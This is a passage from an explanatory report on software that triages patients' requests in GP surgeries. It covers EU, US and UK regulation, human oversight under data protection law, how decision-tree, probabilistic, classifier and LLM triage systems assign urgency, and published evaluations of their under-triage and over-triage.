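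### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI by use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" alongside software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. That wording plainly covers triage software in hospital emergency departments. It less clearly covers a family doctor's online form, because most of the requests are not emergencies, although the form has to identify the few that are.

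This uncertainty matters less for many products, because AI that is itself a medical device is also high-risk under Article 6(1) if it needs a notified body's assessment, and Rule 11 puts most triage tools in that position. Annex III still adds a requirement for public bodies, and private ones providing public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a listed system. Point 5(a) separately covers AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential services, including health care. It might apply to a tool that decides who qualifies for a service, rather than how soon they are seen.

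High-risk status doesn't ban unsupervised triage. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it), override a result and stop the system. The article doesn't require a clinician to approve each disposition in advance. A hospital could probably comply by having a trained supervisor watch a live list, if that person had the time and authority to step in.

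The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The two timetables are sixteen months apart for an emergency triage system, so a supplier should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act. The separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which covers a chatbot that takes symptoms, also had a start date of 2 August 2026, and the Commission's proposal did not postpone it.

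The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, but it was still consulting on them in September, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The trade body MedTech Europe complained that devices combining fixed rules with AI faced legal uncertainty. Many triage products combine the two. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a pure question tree like NHS Pathways probably falls outside it. Adding a model that processes free text would probably bring the product within the definition.

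Great Britain has no equivalent Act. A British company must follow the EU one if it sells its system there.

### The United States

In the United States, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must support or make recommendations to a health care professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. A tool that tells a patient with abdominal pain to stay at home doesn't qualify, because its user is not a professional. Software that advises a triage nurse might qualify, unless the nurse can't see why it chose a low priority or has no time to check.

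The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency is now more lenient toward software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance could not extend the exemption to software for patients, because the statute limits it to software for professionals.

Losing the exemption doesn't mean that the FDA will act. Under a separate policy on software and mobile apps, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain low-risk functions. Its examples include questionnaires that take a user through signs and symptoms and recommend the most suitable type of health care facility, which closely matches first-contact triage. A simple symptom checker can therefore meet the legal definition of a device and still reach patients without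 FDA review. But the policy is discretionary, and the FDA wrote its examples with checklists in mind. Relying on those examples would be risky for a supplier whose large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces free-form answers, judges urgency from open conversation.

States have focused on who or what patients think they are talking to. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed professional is providing the care. Oregon has barred non-human systems from using nursing titles. A triage line that introduced its software as "your nurse" would face legal trouble in either state, even if its advice were accurate.

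An earlier California law, AB 3030, deals more directly with supervision. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. This requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, or if the message is administrative, such as appointment scheduling. With triage software, a message can be both administrative and clinical. If the software chose an appointment date after reading a patient's description of abdominal pain, "Your appointment is on the 14th" also conveys a clinical decision.

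A few states go further and reserve certain decisions for people. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that stops AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care, and Nevada restricts AI that offers such care. California's SB 1120 requires that a doctor or another competent licensed professional make any health insurer's decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. It shows that a legislature can let software approve requests but require a human to make any refusal, though it doesn't cover decisions at a clinic's front desk.

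### Decisions with no meaningful human involvement

Data protection law comes closest to regulating unsupervised triage directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies whether the software is a scripted question tree or a neural network.

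A triage decision can easily be significant enough. European regulators' guidelines list decisions that affect access to health services as an example of significant decisions. Sending a patient to a pharmacy, or making one with appendicitis wait ten days, would be hard to call trivial. Giving a patient the same-day appointment they requested might not count.

The UK rewrote these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. The new articles allow solely automated decisions in most fields if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Parliament kept the tighter restriction for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, which includes health data. Symptoms typed into a surgery's form are health data, so the relaxation changes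 little for triage software.

A surgery that wants software to make such decisions alone has two routes, one of which is the patient's explicit consent. Consent must be given freely, and it is doubtful that a patient in pain does so by ticking a box on the only form available. The surgery would have a stronger case that consent was free if patients who declined could have a person triage the same request without losing their place in the queue.

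Under the other route, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the patient, or a law must require or authorise it. The processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest with a basis in law. NHS patients don't usually have a contract with their surgery, so the surgery would have to identify a law that authorises the decision. Its general duty to provide care might be enough, but that argument is far from secure. Surgeries normally handle medical records on the ground that the processing is necessary for health care, but that ground is not among the conditions for solely automated decisions, so a supplier can't rely on it to justify them.

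These requirements don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define the phrase further, though ministers may do so by regulation. It requires organisations to consider how far profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, produced the result. Under the European guidelines, which are more specific, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

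Three common arrangements look weak on that test. A GP who reviews the morning's bookings at lunchtime was not involved in the decisions, because the patients already had their answers. A clinician who approves forty triage decisions in five minutes has the authority to change them but hasn't considered them. A receptionist who sees each suggestion before it goes out may have time to consider it but lack the competence. Data protection law doesn't require the reviewer to be a clinician, but a receptionist who may not use clinical judgement can hardly overrule the software on urgency. Passing doubtful cases to a clinician might suffice, if the receptionist did it often and the clinician responded.

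In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an urgency label from triage software could count as an automated decision if staff nearly always followed it. British courts don't have to follow the ruling but may take it into account. A surgery can prepare for this argument by recording how often staff change the label, and why.

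### The English safety standards

Two NHS standards require a written case that the software is safe. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the product into use, such as a surgery. The manufacturer and the organisation each need a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each also needs a hazard log and a safety case report. The log lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what prevents it, and the report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards apply whether or not the product is a medical device. For example, if an AI receptionist only takes messages and falls outside device law, its hazard log should still include the risk of losing a message.

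One entry in the hazard log might be that the software labels abdominal pain with fainting as routine. The manufacturer's controls could include a fixed rule that catches the word "fainted" whatever the model predicts. The surgery might add its own control, that a GP reads every routine form by the end of the day. If the surgery later stops reading those forms, it has removed that control and must reassess the hazard, even though the software has not changed. This makes DCB0160 the most practical English check on a gradual move towards unsupervised use, if somebody keeps the log up to date.

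NHS England's South East survey suggests that many surgeries could not easily show that their suppliers had met their own legal obligations. The consultancy Redmoor Health carried out the survey in mid-2025, contacting 46 suppliers and obtaining information on about 60% of the products. The survey confirmed that AI triage and routing tools were in use at 136 practices.

The survey's compliance list contains seven triage and routing products. Two of them, PATCHS and InTouchNow's receptionist, are marked "yes" for DCB0129, and the other five are marked "unknown". One entry, eConsult's, gives a device class, which is class I. The survey expected triage products to be class IIa, but no supplier on the list reported that class for any product. Some companies gave a general assurance that they met all the requirements but named no standard.

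These poor records don't prove poor safety. "Unknown" may only mean that a busy company skipped a question. Anima, whose triage tool was in 93 of the 136 practices, gave a generic "yes" for triage, but its entry for letter filing on the same platform lists DCB0129 compliance and class I. The survey is also inconsistent about whether PATCHS replied. Still, a surgery is entitled to see the safety case before patients use the product, and a supplier that has one can send it the same day.

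Individual practices or small groups of them bought the products in the survey and were responsible for checking them. None of the region's integrated care boards, the bodies that plan local NHS services, had commissioned any of them. A hospital trust may have a department to carry out these checks, but a surgery may have to rely on a practice manager and a GP with an interest in computers.

### Learner plates for AI

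The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent panel that the MHRA set up in September 2025, published 44 recommendations for reform on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Several address weaknesses that triage software exposes. The Commission found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks. It added that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. It also recommended financial penalties for manufacturers who break the rules.

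The best-known proposal is staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorisation once it had performed safely with real patients. According to HTN, the early stages could involve partnerships with health care providers that had shown they were ready for AI.

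For the abdominal pain form, the first stage might let the software propose dispositions, with a clinician approving each one. A later stage might let it book appointments alone for a short list of minor complaints. Such staging would suit triage better than the present system, in which a class I product can go to every surgery in the country on the day its manufacturer registers it. Unlike a driving instructor, who sees the learner's mistakes at once, a surgery may not hear about a patient whom the software wrongly reassured. Supervision in the early stages would therefore have to include finding out what happened to those patients.

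Two other ideas from the Commission's meetings are easy to confuse with this one. One is "earned autonomy", which the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record for February. Under this model, a manufacturer with a strong record of responsible practice might go through lighter checks before selling its next product. Despite the name, the model did not involve letting software act without a clinician. The chair described it as theoretical and not under active development.

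HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) reported in June on a later discussion of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Commissioners advised that agents should demonstrate their capability over time before taking on riskier work, much as junior clinicians do. They also welcomed a proposal to set the level of regulation by how autonomously an agent acts, but asked for work on what other factors should count. British device classification doesn't currently use autonomy in this way. Doing so would deal with the PATCHS problem, in which removing the human may leave the class unchanged.

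The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this did not change the law. The MHRA has promised to consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device and how to classify it, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). It also plans to assess a product's intended purpose by its functions, design and context of use. That could make it harder for a supplier to describe a tool as assisting staff when surgeries use it without them. The commitment on staged authorisation is only to explore it.

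Parliament is considering a Health Bill that would let ministers create a licensing scheme for medical devices. Under such a scheme, the MHRA could assess and license products itself, work that approved bodies now do. The bill leaves the details to later regulations, so it doesn't settle whether a tool that triages abdominal pain would need a licence.

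## How the systems turn a complaint into a decision

Software that handles a request from start to finish performs nine steps. Products differ most in how they assign urgency, but they can mishandle a request at any step.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the patient | Name, date of birth, address | A match to one medical record | No match, or someone else's record |
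| Take the complaint | Speech, typed text or a choice from a list | A complaint the software can process | A misheard word, or a minor symptom mentioned first |
| Screen for red flags | The complaint and a few fixed questions | Emergency advice, or a signal to carry on | The patient describes the red flag in unexpected words |
| Ask follow-up questions | The complaint so far | Duration, severity and risk factors | The question that matters never comes up, or the patient gives up |
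| Assign urgency | All the answers | A level such as "same day" | Under-triage or over-triage |
| Match to a service and slot | Urgency, the surgery's rules, free appointments | A slot, a pharmacy or a duty list | Nothing suitable is free, or a rule is out of date |
| Book or redirect | The chosen slot or service | A confirmed appointment or an instruction | The booking fails, or the pharmacy sends the patient back |
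| Give safety-netting advice | The disposition and the complaint | Warning signs and whom to contact | Advice too general to act on, or in the wrong language |
| Record | Everything above | A summary and an audit trail | The summary leaves out a symptom |

Each step works on the output of the one before, so early mistakes are hard to undo. If the software transcribes "fainted" as "painted", no later step will take the faint into account.

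### EMMA, a telephone agent

EMMA, which QuantumLoop Technologies sells to GP surgeries, mainly covers the early steps. It answers the phone for nearly one million patients, according to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), by the patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, describes a typical call. Callers describe the problem in their own words and answer some questions, usually including their name, date of birth and address. EMMA sends this to the surgery as a written request. A member of staff reads it and decides what happens next, and a GP makes any clinical decision.

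EMMA can make mistakes even in this limited job. *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, by the blogger rorycellanjones, describes a visit to a west London surgery where EMMA recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". When callers said they needed medication, it didn't ask which one, so staff had to phone them back. The surgery has since given notice on the contract. Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery* says patients of a practice in North Lincolnshire reported mistakes with dates of birth. When EMMA can't recognise a word, it may ask the caller to spell it. This is sensible because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug, but Healthwatch Doncaster points out that most people can't spell their medication. QuantumLoop responds in Digital Trends' *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* that EMMA supports multiple accents and that callers can ask for a human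 at any time.

It is less clear whether EMMA also triages. QuantumLoop Technologies' listing for public-sector buyers, *EMMA AI*, advertises "automated triage and acuity assessment" and signposting to 111 and 999. It also leaves clinical decisions to qualified professionals, and the company's separate supplier profile describes automated triage as "coming soon". Some of the difference may come from local settings, since surgeries can change the triage pathways and the thresholds for escalating a call. One patient told Healthwatch Doncaster that she rang an automated line while in severe pain, that it kept failing to understand her, and that she was told to go to the emergency department. She hung up, and the surgery's figures counted the call as answered. A buyer should therefore ask which dispositions the agent can give under the surgery's own settings, and test those.

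### GP Triage, a product sold as autonomous

GP Triage covers all nine steps. GP Triage Ltd (2026) calls the product an "autonomous triage and booking platform" in *GP Triage*, its service description for NHS buyers. The following account of how the product works is the company's own and is not evidence of how well it works.

The software first checks the patient's identity against a national NHS database. An AI module then asks questions that depend on the previous answers, to establish what is wrong, how long it has lasted and what risk factors the patient has. The software classes the request as urgent, semi-urgent or routine, and sends administrative requests to the office staff. It then acts on the class according to rules agreed with the surgery. For a patient with abdominal pain, it might book a same-day slot. If none is free, it follows a fallback rule, such as adding the patient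 to the duty team's list or asking the patient to phone the surgery.

That last fallback is risky for urgent requests. It sends patients back to the phone queue just after the software has classed them as urgent, and staff may not notice unless they look at the dashboard.

Staff can see every request on the dashboard and can reassign or escalate any of them. The company uses this to argue that no AI feature operates "without clinical visibility or governance". But a booking takes effect whether or not anyone opens the dashboard, and the company's main selling point is that clinicians don't have to do the initial sorting. On the ladder of autonomy, GP Triage therefore decides alone unless the surgery assigns someone to check, in which case it decides with review afterwards.

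The company says the AI module is a class IIb medical device, certified through a partner that supplies it, and that the booking and workflow software is not a medical device. If so, an outside body has examined how the module assesses patients, but may not have examined the surgery's rule for what happens when every urgent slot is full.

### Decision trees

The oldest way to assign urgency is a decision tree such as NHS Pathways, in which clinicians fix every question and branch in advance. Such a tree can be stored as a diagram. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) converted 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide into a form that software can follow. Most points on a chart are yes-or-no questions. The others give advice, such as "see your doctor", or send the patient to another chart, sometimes after a short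 explanation. The first question on the abdominal pain chart is whether the patient has had similar pain that comes and goes.

A clinician investigating a bad outcome from a decision tree can find the question that caused it and rewrite it. However, a patient with two symptoms must choose one to start from, and one who would answer "sort of" must choose yes or no. A tree can also miss a worrying combination. Mild pain, a slight fever and a missed period might each lead down a reassuring branch unless the tree includes a question about them together.

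### Probabilistic symptom checkers

A probabilistic checker combines the answers instead of following a single path. It starts with how common each condition is and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the patient has it after every answer.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 2% of adults who report abdominal pain through a form have appendicitis. The checker asks whether the pain has moved to the lower right. Of patients with appendicitis, 60% say yes, and so do 10% of the others. For a patient who says yes, the probability of appendicitis is

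(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 11%.

Of 1,000 patients, 12 with appendicitis and 98 without it would say yes, so the chance that a patient who says yes has appendicitis is 12 in 110, or about 11%. For a patient who says no, the chance is about 0.9%.

The checker still needs a rule for turning probability into urgency. Its designers might decide that any patient with more than a 5% chance of appendicitis should see a doctor the same day. At 11%, this patient would qualify, even though appendicitis remains unlikely. Someone with a 90% chance of a cold can wait, so the threshold has to depend on how dangerous the condition is. To set it, the designers have to decide how many unnecessary appointments to accept for each case caught.

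The simplest version, naive Bayes, assumes that once the condition is known, each answer is independent of the others. Suppose fever is two and a half times as common in appendicitis as in other abdominal pain. If a patient also reports fever, the estimated probability of appendicitis rises from 11% to 23%. If the checker then treats "shivery" as another clue of the same strength, the estimate rises to 43%, although the patient may have described one fever twice. A starting figure taken from hospital patients, who are sicker on average, would also make appendicitis look too likely in people filling in a GP's form.

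Australia uses a probabilistic system nationally. Healthdirect Australia's *Quality and safety of Healthdirect’s triage service statement* explains that software from Infermedica supports the nurses on Healthdirect's helpline and powers an online symptom checker that patients use without a nurse. Healthdirect piloted the software on the helpline in one state in 2022 and extended it nationally in 2023. Clinical experts used a large database of evidence to define the rules of the software's probability model.

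Developers can also estimate the probabilities from data on past patients. *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care* (Entezarjou, Edstedt Bonamy and colleagues, 2020) describes a naive Bayes model built from histories that patients had entered digitally. The model divided patients into those who needed an urgent physical examination and those who didn't.

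### Classifiers trained on past requests

A classifier learns to predict urgency from examples, without a list of diseases. Developers give it thousands of old requests, each labelled by urgency, and it adjusts its weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

The developers built the first version of PATCHS AI Triage, the flagging tool described earlier, using 43,998 requests to 52 practices. Brown and colleagues explain that the labels were the flags practice staff had put on those requests. "Emergency" meant the patient could come to harm if nobody resolved the problem within 24 hours, and "urgent" meant within 48. The developers trained the model on 90% of the requests and tested it on the rest. They tuned it to miss as few flagged requests as possible, because patients and staff told them this mattered most.

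That tuning matters because urgent requests are rare. Staff flagged only 6.5% of 122,504 PATCHS requests as urgent or emergency, so a program that called everything routine would be 93.5% accurate but miss every urgent request. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) gives a less extreme example. On emergency department complaints written by an LLM, a small language model called DistilBERT was 96% accurate but found only 59% of the urgent cases. A much simpler statistical model was 81% accurate but found 87% of them, so it might be the better choice for a safety filter.

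A classifier also learns to repeat the decisions of the people who labelled its examples. Receptionists typically look at PATCHS requests first. If they often marked vague chest tightness in women as routine, the model would do the same, and a test against labels from the same staff would score the repeated mistake as correct. To find such errors, developers need independent clinicians to label a sample, or records of what later happened to the patients.

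The problem can get worse once the classifier is in use. In Brown and colleagues' trial, if staff leave a pre-filled PATCHS prediction unchanged, it counts as the practice's decision. If developers later train a new version on those decisions, some of the "human" labels will be the old model's own output. This could happen soon. The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes a study that will build new PATCHS models from practices' historic data, including data from practices with the AI switched on. The study will compare four kinds of model, from logistic regression to an LLM, and test whether any can replicate clinicians' triage decisions. Labels from practices with the AI switched off would be safer to train on.

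### Conversational LLMs

An LLM can take the complaint, ask the questions and assign urgency in one conversation. The supplier gives it instructions, such as a list of allowed dispositions and a rule against diagnosing. The model generates each reply piece by piece from these instructions and the patient's messages, using patterns learned in training. It handles misspellings, multiple symptoms and patients who correct themselves well.

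The model, though, has no checklist to show that it asked about every red flag unless the supplier adds one. It may stop asking questions too soon or accept the patient's own explanation. It can give a reason for its decision, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect what led to the decision.

An LLM may also give different answers to the same case. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran an LLM ten times on each of 50 written cases, asking it to choose one of five urgency bands. Its answer changed at least once in a fifth of the cases. A larger problem was that it got 12 of the 50 wrong on all ten runs. Taking the most common answer from several runs would not have fixed those 12.

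### One vague complaint, two designs

Suppose a 58-year-old woman writes to her GP surgery: "Can't seem to get a proper breath since the weekend, worse on the stairs. Probably just unfit." She flew home from holiday on Saturday and has a sore calf, but sees no reason to mention either. She may have a blood clot in her lungs and needs to go to hospital now.

A red-flag filter that searches for "short of breath" or "chest pain" finds neither phrase. The form then takes her through a simple decision tree for breathing problems. She isn't struggling to breathe while sitting still, so she answers "no" to the first question. She also ticks "no" to whether the problem started suddenly, because she noticed it at some point over the weekend and that doesn't seem sudden to her. She has some tightness but wouldn't call it pain, so she ticks "no" for chest pain too. The form offers her a routine appointment.

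Given the same message, an LLM could identify a weekend as too short a time to become unfit. A question about what she had been doing before the problem started might bring up the flight, and after a question about her legs, the LLM might send her to the emergency department. It could equally accept "just unfit", follow up with a question about how often she exercises and offer the same routine appointment.

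The two designs differ in how they handle the question about suddenness. The tree has to record her uncertainty as a "no", and every later step depends on that answer. The LLM can leave the question open and ask again, though it may not. A better tree would also have caught the clot, by asking every breathless patient about recent travel and leg pain. If a clinician adds those questions, every later patient who reaches that part of the tree will get them. Improving the LLM means rewriting its instructions and then testing them on many wordings, because success with this message doesn't ensure success with the next.

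### An LLM that follows a published guideline

Hybrid systems are meant to combine the LLM's ability to interpret ordinary language with the tree's fixed rules. One such system, TriageMD, uses Liu and colleagues' flowcharts. An LLM chooses the chart, interprets each reply and phrases the next question in friendly language. For every reply, it records whether the patient stayed on topic and answered the question, whether the answer was yes or no, and whether the patient sounded unsure. It moves on only after a clear yes or no, so if the breathless woman typed "sort of", it should ask again.

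Liu and colleagues tested the system on patients simulated by LLMs. It handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, where staying at the same question when in doubt counted as acceptable. It wrongly moved on after 1.9% of brief replies and 0.3% of vague ones. If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.9% per reply would give a patient who answered eight questions about a 7% chance of at least one error.

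Choosing the chart was harder. The system picked the right one for about 85% of opening statements, and often chose wrongly when patients mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Liu and colleagues suggest also showing patients the three closest charts, which included the right one 95% of the time. But the breathless woman would then have to choose between "breathing problems" and "tiredness", when she has already put her breathlessness down to being unfit.

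Janiszewski and colleagues built ALLMTS, which follows a commercial set of telephone guidelines for triage nurses. Each guideline lists questions under every disposition, from "call 911" down to home care. The system works from a note of the call, like those triage nurses write.

 

The system first extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling. It then searches 314 guidelines by similarity of meaning and keeps 50, from which the LLM picks one. The LLM uses the note to mark every question in that guideline true or false. One question, for example, is whether the patient's vomit contains blood, other than a few red streaks on a single occasion. Under a fixed rule that starts from the most urgent level, the first question marked true sets the disposition. Some questions lead to a more suitable guideline, and the process starts again there. The LLM never chooses the urgency itself,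 and a nurse can see which question decided the case.

Janiszewski and colleagues tested ALLMTS on 566 invented cases with 14 possible dispositions. An LLM drafted the cases, two nurse editors reviewed each one, and a panel of five triage nurses validated them. Every method in the comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting.

| Method | Correct disposition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
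|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| LLM reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| LLM searches the web and decides | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| LLM decides from the note alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the LLM the right guideline. Making it answer each question added another five percentage points. On a subset of 50 cases, ALLMTS got 98% right and the nurse panel got 94%.

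These results make ALLMTS look better than it is, as its developers partly acknowledge. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test a particular question in a particular guideline. An LLM without the guideline had to guess its cutoff between, say, four hours and 24. On two outside sets of cases, ALLMTS got only 41% and 58% right, and under-triaged 34% and 29% (counting cases in which it reached no disposition). Clinical experts judged that many of those cases lacked the detail the guidelines require, and that a nurse would have needed to ask another question.

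ALLMTS can't ask questions. It treats anything missing from the note as absent, so if the breathless woman didn't mention her flight, it would process her case as if she hadn't flown. That is reasonable when a nurse has asked the questions and written down the answers, but dangerous when patients write their own account. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown, then question the caller or pass the case to a nurse. Until someone tests that version, the 95% figure applies only to software working from a complete note, which is just part of a gatekeeper's job.

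### When a full appointment book changes the urgency

Urgency depends on how soon the patient could come to harm, so a patient with suspected appendicitis is as urgent on a fully booked day as on an empty one. But the number of appointments left can still influence the software's decision without anyone intending it.

A shortage of appointments can affect the system's decisions through its training labels or its settings. If staff marked borderline requests as routine on days when the surgery was full, a classifier trained on those labels will apply some of that strictness every day. QuantumLoop also lets practice managers and authorised administrators adjust EMMA's escalation thresholds, so a surgery with too many urgent calls could raise the threshold until the number of escalated calls fits its available appointments.

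Ranking requests against each other has a similar effect. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) presents models that judge which of two patient messages is more urgent and use those judgments to sort the inbox. A place in the queue has no deadline, so the tenth message might get an answer by noon on a quiet day but wait until the next day on a busy one. The paper warns that a low-urgency message could stay at the bottom as new ones arrive. A surgery using this method would need to set a maximum wait for every message.

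Healthdirect Australia chooses the level of care and the service in separate steps. Its probabilistic software recommends a level of care based on the patient's symptoms and risk factors. Another program, the Outcomes Rules Engine, then matches that recommendation to services using the time, the patient's location and each service's entry rules. The same recommendation can therefore lead to a GP in one place and an urgent care clinic in another.

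Surgeries can do the same in their records. For the patient with abdominal pain, the software might record the urgency as "same day", with the answers that led to it. In a separate entry, it might record that no same-day slot was free at 11.40am and that it offered an appointment the next morning. If it kept only the booking, a reviewer could not tell whether the software had under-triaged the patient or the surgery had run out of same-day appointments, and so would not know whether to correct the software or add appointments.

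## Testing a system before patients use it

A test before launch gives the software a set of cases, compares its dispositions with a reference standard and scores the differences. The test designers' choices at each stage can change the result as much as switching software would. The best-known recent test found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. When other researchers gave the same emergencies to six other models, the figure ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how they asked for the answer.

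### Cases, reference standard and score

Most tests use vignettes, which are written patient cases. They put no one at risk, and the tester can include as many rare emergencies as they want. But whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the triage by choosing the relevant facts and putting them in order. A vignette about appendicitis will probably mention that the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, which a patient filling in a surgery's form may mention last or leave out.

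Who writes the cases also matters. ALLMTS, for example, did far better on cases from the company that owns its guidelines than on cases from outside.

For the reference standard, testers can use doctors' opinions, the urgency a nurse recorded at the time, or what later happened to the patient. Doctors may disagree, and a nurse's record includes any mistakes the nurse made. Outcomes are more objective but can mislead. If chest pain turns out to be a strained muscle, the patient didn't need the emergency department, but sending them there may have been right given what was known at the time.

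The score has to separate dangerous errors from inconvenient ones. Overall accuracy doesn't do this, because emergencies are usually a small share of the test cases. A useful report gives under-triage and over-triage separately for each level of urgency, along with how far the advice was from the correct level. For example, sending a patient with appendicitis to a GP the same afternoon is a smaller error than telling them to take a laxative.

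### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) started testing it two days later and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and oxygen levels. They varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone had offered an opinion (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example through lack of insurance. Each detail had two options, which gave 16 combinations per vignette and 960 responses in total.

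Three doctors independently graded every vignette, using published guidelines, and agreed closely. Grade A was for patients who could safely watch their symptoms at home, B for those who needed an appointment in the coming weeks, C for those who should see a doctor in 24 to 48 hours, and D for those who needed the emergency department at once. The doctors accepted only one grade for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring grades for the other half.

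In cases where only one level was acceptable, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale, with 93% of responses correct at level B and 77% at level C, compared with 35% at level A and 48% at level D. Most of its errors at level A were recommendations to see a doctor within weeks, and it sent none of those patients to hospital. Its errors at level D were more serious, because in 33 of 64 responses it told a patient who needed the emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

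Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of its explanations, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide, a warning sign of failing breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) argued that the study's 960 responses did not amount to 960 separate tests, because the 16 variations seldom changed the answer.

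The reference standard influenced the result just as much. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables list 12 scenarios, including appendicitis, for which the doctors accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of its 384 responses to these scenarios, and the study counted those responses as correct. If the doctors had accepted only D (the emergency department) for all 12, the under-triage rate across all 448 pooled responses would have been about 70%, compared with about 8% when C is also accepted for those 12.

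Two other findings depend less on these choices. The first is about a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. In one scenario the patient had thought of a method, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood results to the same scenario, it appeared in none. Blood results don't affect whether such a patient needs a crisis line, so this is a fault whatever grade the doctors gave.

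The software also relied heavily on information that patients at home rarely have. On level A cases, it over-triaged 34% of the time when the vignette included findings and 95% of the time when it gave only symptoms and history. A tool's performance on vignettes that include blood tests and oxygen levels is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a surgery's online form.

### The same vignettes in other formats

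The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study told the software to use only the information in the message and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this format affected the result. The team, mostly at Macquarie University in Sydney, ran the 60 vignettes, without the added variations, through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

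The researchers first used the original prompt. They then rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping all the facts, and let the models answer freely. Two LLM judges converted each free answer into a single-letter answer. In another format, the models received the rewritten message but had to reply with a single letter. The table shows how many responses under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

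| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variations | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
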